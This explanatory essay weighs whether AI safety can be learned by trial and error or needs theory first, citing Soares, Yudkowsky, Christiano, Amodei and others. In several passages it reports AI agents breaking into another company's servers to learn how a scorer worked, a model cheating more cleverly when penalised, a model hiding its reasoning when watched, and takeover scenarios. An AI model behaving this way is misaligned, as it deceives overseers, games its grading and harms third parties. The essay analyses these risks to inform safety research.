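AI also does a lot of capability research. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a person's, and the figure does not separate safety work from capability work. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

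AI can most easily automate work whose results a computer can check. This includes pretraining research, where a computer can measure whether a new method lowers the loss, and mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and that the first proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Nobody could have read the first version, but a computer could check it. An AI system can therefore produce a correct result long before people understand it.

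Chen and colleagues deliberately chose safety problems that are easy to score, and warn that their results may not carry over to others. No benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has noticed. It is also hard to score attempts to supervise a model that knows more than its judges, or to find out what a model knows but does not report. On such tasks, an automated researcher could make mistakes or cheat without anyone noticing.

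Some failures also take much longer to observe. One chip can complete 1,440 half-hour training runs in a month, but only ten three-day runs. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

AI could accelerate capability research more than safety research even if it speeds up the tasks it takes over by the same factor in both. Suppose a capability project and a safety project each take ten days. People must spend one day checking the capability project and five days checking the safety project, and AI can do the rest. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the capability project takes 1.9 days and the safety project 5.5, so capability research now moves almost three times as fast as safety research. The numbers are invented, but Pachocki expects the same pattern.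 He thinks AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to match the full acceleration possible in pretraining.

### How far the evidence supports a widening gap

METR's time horizons, the short lives of hard benchmarks and OpenAI's loss together provide strong evidence that AI capability is growing quickly. The loss also suggests that growth accelerated sharply in 2026, at least at OpenAI.

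Understanding has grown as well. Researchers can describe many more of the neurons in GPT-2 XL than they could in 2023, though by a looser standard. Anthropic's models show less of the biased reasoning that contributed to the company's incidents, and AI agents can fix at least some known failures in a few days. More capable models also give researchers better tools and more informative failures to study.

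But GPT-2 is seven years old, and safety depends on understanding the newest models. The evidence on those suggests that the gap is widening. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, model auditors at two companies expect their work to get harder, and Anthropic's audits gave no warning of its most serious incidents. Most of this evidence comes from the developers, who may have reasons to stress the power of their products, although admitting that an audit failed would not obviously help sell them. The evidence also covers only a few models over about a year, which is too short a period to establish a trend.

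The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company could collect better evidence. They could plant the same kinds of hidden flaw in every new model and record how many flaws auditors find and how long the search takes. If auditors found fewer in each generation despite having better tools, understanding would be falling further behind development, at least for those kinds of flaw.

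## Whether safety can be learned by trial and error

Evaluators can plant only the kinds of flaw somebody has already thought of. Developers often discover new kinds when a system fails, much as engineers discovered why boilers burst. Many AI researchers expect to make advanced AI safe by building systems, watching them fail and correcting the faults. Others think this will work only until a system can overpower the people correcting it, and conclude that people need a theory of such systems before anyone builds one.

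### The argument for theory first

Nate Soares of MIRI made the case in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expects any AI system powerful enough to endanger the world to act as if it cares about outcomes, because companies are trying to build systems that can achieve a specific result over a long period despite surprises. He also expects those outcomes to be odd things that happened to go along with high scores in training, and nothing that people would value. He then describes three obstacles:

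1. Research that helps people direct an AI system also helps them make it more powerful. Soares expects the inside of a language model to be a mess of coincidences and makeshift tricks. Someone who untangles it will probably see what is holding the model back before seeing how to aim it.
2. Without a mature science, regulators can't tell a real solution from a fake one. One company will tell them that its model rarely says bad words, another that its model can't deceive people yet, and another that its AI systems will report each other for misbehaving.
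3. The first time a system really could take over, people will have to trust a theory that nobody has tested under those conditions.

Scaling laws and µP support the first point to some extent, since both did more for performance than for safety. But understanding a model can also help make it safer without helping to improve its performance. For example, a developer can use a neuron that detects harmful text without learning anything about how to make the model more capable.

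The third obstacle applies to theories as much as to engineering, so Soares does not think a theory would be enough. He would rather stop building such systems and look for another way to get the same benefits, such as uploading (running copies of human minds on computers). His second choice is to make AI a science again.

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The chapter on how companies approach the problem has the title "An Alchemy, Not a Science", the same charge that Rahimi made in 2017. The case against trial and error depends on three premises:

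- Systems that could overpower people differ in important ways from those that people can test safely.
- The first serious failure of such a system may be final.
- Safety methods that developers found by trial and error on weaker systems will not carry over.

### Testing a would-be dictator

Soares illustrates the first premise with a country that is considering making a man called Bob its dictator. The citizens could make him pretend dictator of a small town and watch whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his behaviour there is little evidence of what he will do once he can order the army to intimidate parliament. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, applies this to AI, arguing that a system people can test safely has no realistic way to kill everyone, but a later system might.

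His other example is Newton's mechanics. Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is off by less than one part in a billion at the speed of a satellite in low orbit. At 90% of the speed of light, the true energy is about 3.2 times what the formula gives. Before Einstein, the only hints that Newton's mechanics was wrong were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

Models behave differently when they notice that someone is watching. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra recognised many of its tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares people testing a very capable system to an eight-year-old choosing between adult job candidates, some of whom are manipulative.

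However, developers can see some bad behaviour long before a system could overpower anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so on the real internet, though they were far too weak to take over a country. The premise is most convincing for a system that behaves well, because observers can't tell whether it would still do so if it had a realistic chance of taking over.

A common objection is that capability grows gradually. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that, if current approaches work, the first superintelligence will probably resemble slightly weaker systems developers have already trained many times. A reply to *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a post critical of the book, argues that it is still necessary to generalise from a safe situation to a dangerous one, even when the change between them is continuous.

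The reply is right that one system will be the first that could win, but the size of the step up to that system matters too. Fermi could predict when his reactor would start because he had just measured a slightly smaller pile. Gradual growth helps in the same way if developers have time to measure between steps. METR's time horizon grew about 200-fold in three years. If progress were ten times as fast, the same growth would take less than four months, and the horizon would grow almost eightfold in the six weeks that investigators took to report on the Hugging Face attack.

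### A ladder in the dark

Yudkowsky stated the second premise in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he wrote that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. The 2025 book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. *A non-review* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest that its development is like climbing such a ladder. It adds that the book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked.

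How reassuring a good record is depends on what one assumes about the ladder. Suppose there are 20 rungs and exactly one is fatal. The chance that the first rung is fatal is 1 in 20. After ten safe rungs, the fatal one must be among the other ten, so the chance for the next rung has risen to 1 in 10. Now suppose instead that every rung has the same unknown chance of being fatal, and that before the climb every value from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After n safe rungs, the estimated chance for the next one is

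1 / (n + 2)

Under this assumption, the danger falls from 1 in 2 at the start to 1 in 12 after ten safe rungs, while under the other assumption the same ten successes double it. So the record alone cannot settle the matter, and the two sides have to discuss how a failure would become permanent.

According to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, the head of ARC, thinks humanity might find it hard to recover from an incident like the Hugging Face attack if the model were several generations more capable. A system that takes control of its own grading has a reason to keep that control, and a company might not be able to afford to undo the damage. thezvi suspects that many people don't believe this, and lists milder outcomes: the system might lose interest once it has its reward, it might decide the risk isn't worth taking, or people might notice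 in time.

The 2026 incidents were serious failures of frontier models, and people survived them. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano calls the harm from them very small, but says that similar behaviour in much more powerful systems could do irreversible harm. The premise is therefore about later, irreversible failures. Developers have had warnings, but it is still unknown whether they will get enough of them before such a failure.

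### Brakes for the first steam carriage

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a case in which trial and error with one machine did not prepare inventors for another. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and other inventors gradually improved it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Pumps had not needed brakes, so improving them further would not have revealed the problem. Cugnot could repair his vehicle and try again, but the post argues that the developers of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

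The post was a response to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had written that he expects developers to succeed if safety only requires training away problems that are easy to detect. By September 2026 Hubinger was saying that audits were becoming really hard, which suggests that at least some problems are no longer easy to detect.

The commenter who expects superintelligence to resemble earlier systems also found a gap in the post's reasoning. The fact that new problems could appear at any step doesn't make them likely, especially if recent steps went well. The evidence on recent steps is mixed. Some fixes that Anthropic's automated researchers found on small models also worked on larger ones, but OpenAI's model kept cheating when training penalised it for revealing its plans. A former member of OpenAI's alignment team wrote in Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment* that current techniques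 would not work for superhuman systems, yet he was optimistic that developers would muddle through. Some methods do carry over, but nobody can yet predict which ones will.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can sometimes succeed the first time under conditions they could not fully test. They cite space probes, whose designers had robust tools and strong predictive theories. This is the best argument for theory, because a theory can connect test conditions with real ones. But the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb also had a strong theory, and because it omitted one reaction, the yield was more than double what they predicted. A theory of AI would have to be complete as well as accurate, and researchers are likely to discover what it leaves out only by comparing it with real systems.

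### The case for building and correcting

Most supporters of trial and error think that theory has some use but that experience with real systems teaches more. They usually give four reasons.

Steps in capability are small enough to learn from. Amodei believes the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. He thinks good choices can make the risk very small, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the same for much more powerful systems without arguing for it.

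Weaker models also show the same faults in a milder form. In 2016 an OpenAI agent steering a boat in a video game went in circles to collect points. Ten years later OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers to find out how a scorer worked. Both systems pursued their score in a way the developers did not intend, so the early case was a warning. But the comparison also counts against relying on trial and error, because ten years of work on a known fault had not removed it.

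Theories developed without systems to study have often missed what matters. The theorists who designed debate did not foresee that long critiques would sway a judge. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book by Yudkowsky and Soares offers vague theory and parables where readers would expect evidence. A commenter on Soares's essay recalls that the Wright brothers began with the published aerodynamics of their day, found much of it wrong, and collected their own data while improving their gliders. They solved steering once they had a glider good enough to practise with. This example supports learning from real machines, but the brothers measured much more carefully than "trial and error" suggests, and a crash endangered only the pilot.

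Finally, each generation of AI can help people supervise the next. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, discusses a version of this idea from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. People would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and well-aligned systems would stay ahead of badly aligned ones, which would never become strong enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path does not lead to this outcome. thezvi points out that the plan needs a limit on the pace of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

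Soares objects that AI systems will be able to help with capability long before they can help with alignment. The steam engine post adds that developers would be using untried methods on a problem of unknown difficulty, and that the more of the work they give to AI, the harder it becomes to tell whether the work is succeeding. Success is already hard to judge. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

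Even some researchers who work on such plans doubt they are safe enough. In an older talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, a speaker who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10–20% said that plans like his would probably fail the strict safety standards a colleague was proposing.

### Ten new kinds of system

A small calculation shows how much depends on learning between steps. The numbers are invented. Suppose companies will build ten new kinds of AI system, one after another, and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving each. If the chances are independent, the chance of surviving all ten is

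0.95¹⁰ = 0.599

or about 60%. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption about the 5% risk | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|
| It stays the same and the steps are independent | 60% |
| It falls by a fifth after each step | 80% |
| It halves after each step | 90% |
| It grows by a fifth after each step | 24% |
| One shared cause decides all ten together | 95% |

In the second and third rows, people learn from each system. In the fourth, systems become dangerous faster than people learn. In the last, the outcome of every step depends on one unknown fact, such as whether current methods work on superintelligence at all, so if people survive one step, they survive them all.

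The table does not include the pace of development. If companies wait two years between systems instead of one but learn nothing in the extra year, the chance is still 60%. Waiting helps only if people use the time to reduce the risk of the next step. Amodei's objection to cosmic dice is therefore reasonable up to a point, since the risk is not fixed, but it could rise as well as fall.

### How much an AI accident can teach

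Boiler engineers could learn from explosions because the explosions were hard to miss, did only local damage that society could survive, and could be investigated afterwards. AI incidents to date have met these conditions better than incidents involving a system able to overpower people would.

| Condition | AI incidents in 2026 | A system able to overpower people |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the failure | Partly: OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the attack on Hugging Face | Doubtful, if the system can hide what it does |
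| The damage is local | Mostly, although hundreds of agents acted together | Doubtful, since copies of one model can run in many places |
| Society survives | Yes | The main point in dispute |
| Investigators can examine the failure | Partly: they had transcripts but did not establish root causes | Only if people still control the computers |

Locality is weaker for AI than it first appears. Two boilers of the same design rusted at different rates, but every copy of a model has the same parameters and therefore the same flaws. Shared parameters also make repairs faster, because a developer who corrects a model can replace every copy it controls, while boiler owners had to repair their boilers one at a time. A developer loses this advantage if it publishes the parameters or somebody steals them.

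People can currently learn from AI accidents, but less well than the number of incidents might suggest. If AI becomes much more capable, its failures will probably become hard to detect before they become too severe to survive. A developer could therefore see fewer and fewer incidents and conclude that its methods were improving, when its models had only become better at hiding their failures.

### Christiano's view that the fixes are partial

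Christiano stands between the two sides. He helped invent RLHF, one of the field's most successful products of empirical engineering, but he left OpenAI in 2021 mainly to work on conceptual and theoretical questions, as he explained in *AMA*.

Christiano said there that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and people could no longer stop them. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at about even. He does not expect them to do that, so he hopes the real chance is much lower, but he still considers it exceptionally high. He stressed that these are subjective opinions, because nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events to base a number on.

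Christiano's reasons come mostly from experiments and incidents. Training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and some cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano calls the available fixes promising but partial. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and the removal of exploitable rewards to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while rapidly improving one another. So he agrees with the supporters of trial and error about the near future, but is closer to Soares about what follows.

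In this view, theory is a backup. BetaKit reports that Christiano puts ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. He also expects RLHF to break down at some point. If, for illustration, present methods had a 50% chance of failing and a theory would solve the problem in one in ten of those cases, the total risk would fall from 50% to 45%. That reduction would justify far more than eight employees, but most of the risk would remain. This helps explain why Christiano spends much of his time on the pace of development instead of relying on ARC. He also told BetaKit he doubts he will be doing any relevant research in five to ten years unless politics slows AI down.

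Christiano's forecasting record gives some reason for caution about the dates. In *Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Patel gave Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He has said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. His change of view follows the evidence on capability, but the evidence that a superintelligence would take over is less direct, because nobody has observed one.

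### Slowing down until the science catches up

If people can learn from each system but need more time, the natural remedy is to slow down. Supporters of slowing down disagree about who should act first and what they should wait for.

Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise a rival could steal a dangerous model, and the company that developed it would no longer be free to stop. Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, limit how far AI systems may improve their successors, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate and former chief scientist of AISI, thinks governments should slow the race now. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says agreement among fewer than ten people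 might be enough. He complains that company leaders consider only steps that others would take too.

Their reluctance has a commercial cause. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. She also explains that a slowdown would not take existing products away, which is a common misunderstanding. If companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use and study the current ones.

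The economy could also change quickly during a slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has proposed a plan that depends on a US-China agreement and keeps development reversible. Under this plan, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

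Soares's deeper objection to pausing for research is that if alignment research also reveals how to build stronger systems, the pause makes the dangerous step easier for anyone who breaks the agreement. A useful slowdown would therefore have to restrict training as well as allow time for study. It would also need a test for when to end. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" at best and notes that it has no settled methods of measurement, so companies and governments that agreed to wait until the science matures might have no way to tell when it had.

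### Building only what people can analyse

Another answer to the gap is to let companies build only what people can already understand. Soares describes a strict version, in which developers would need a licence to make a system more capable. They would get one only if they had a detailed understanding of the system and a good argument that the next step would not be catastrophic. They could show this understanding by hand-writing small programs that do what only trained networks had done before, or by predicting strange faults before anyone observes them. Regulators could then compare the theories of several competing teams.

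This rule would forbid every frontier model today. Nobody had fully explained even ARC's 432-parameter network when ARC published it. The rule would be much safer than current practice if every country enforced it, but companies would give up most of the benefits of AI for an unknown number of years. Soares accepts that tradeoff, but most governments so far do not.

Narrower limits seem more practical. One is to use AI for important tasks only where engineers can prove the properties they need. Nora Ammann of ARIA discusses formal guarantees and secure code for research and critical infrastructure in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026). Another limit is to forbid features that make models harder to inspect. The hidden recurrence in Astra, which Shlegeris warned about, would be an obvious candidate. Developers could still use trial and error for other features,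 and they would keep one of the ways they learn from their errors. But a developer could follow this rule and still build a system that nobody understands.

Soares also suggests limiting the task, so that anyone who must eventually rely on an untested theory relies on it for as little as possible. Newton's mechanics, for example, is good enough to put a satellite into orbit. Engineers followed a similar rule when they ran boilers well below the pressure that would burst them, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for an AI system.

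### What would change people's minds

These positions reflect a few disagreements about facts, including how fast AI will improve once it does most AI research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance of a rapid, software-driven leap to superintelligence within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, developers will probably get many more rounds of testing.

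They also disagree about how much one can learn about later models from today's. Current models are mostly helpful and polite, and Patel identifies the relevance of this behaviour as another crux between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Soares would expect weak systems to be polite whether or not they become dangerous later, so more polite behaviour should hardly change his mind. That makes the first premise difficult to test, which is the fairest part of the complaint that such arguments are unfalsifiable. The third premise is easier to test because it has consequences for every new generation of models.

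| Disagreement | Would strengthen the case for theory first | Would strengthen the case for trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Do methods carry over? | Fixes for one model keep failing on the next | Fixes work on the next model without changes, as developers forecast |
| Can people still see failures? | Outsiders keep finding serious misbehaviour that the developer's monitoring missed | Auditors find planted flaws as often in stronger models |
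| Can people recover? | Each incident takes longer to contain than the last | Containment stays fast as models improve |
| How large are the steps? | AI research makes capability jump between tests | Growth stays slow enough to test at each stage |
| Can theory predict? | A theory forecasts new faults before training | Theories keep explaining faults only afterwards |

Developers could collect the evidence for the first row now. Before training a new model, a developer could publish a list of the fixes it plans to reuse and the faults it expects to find, and let outside evaluators score the list afterwards. If most of the fixes worked unchanged for several generations of models, supporters of a theory-first approach would have to explain why the next generation should be different. If the fixes kept failing, developers would have strong evidence against relying on trial and error, and would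 have it while their models were still weak enough to correct.
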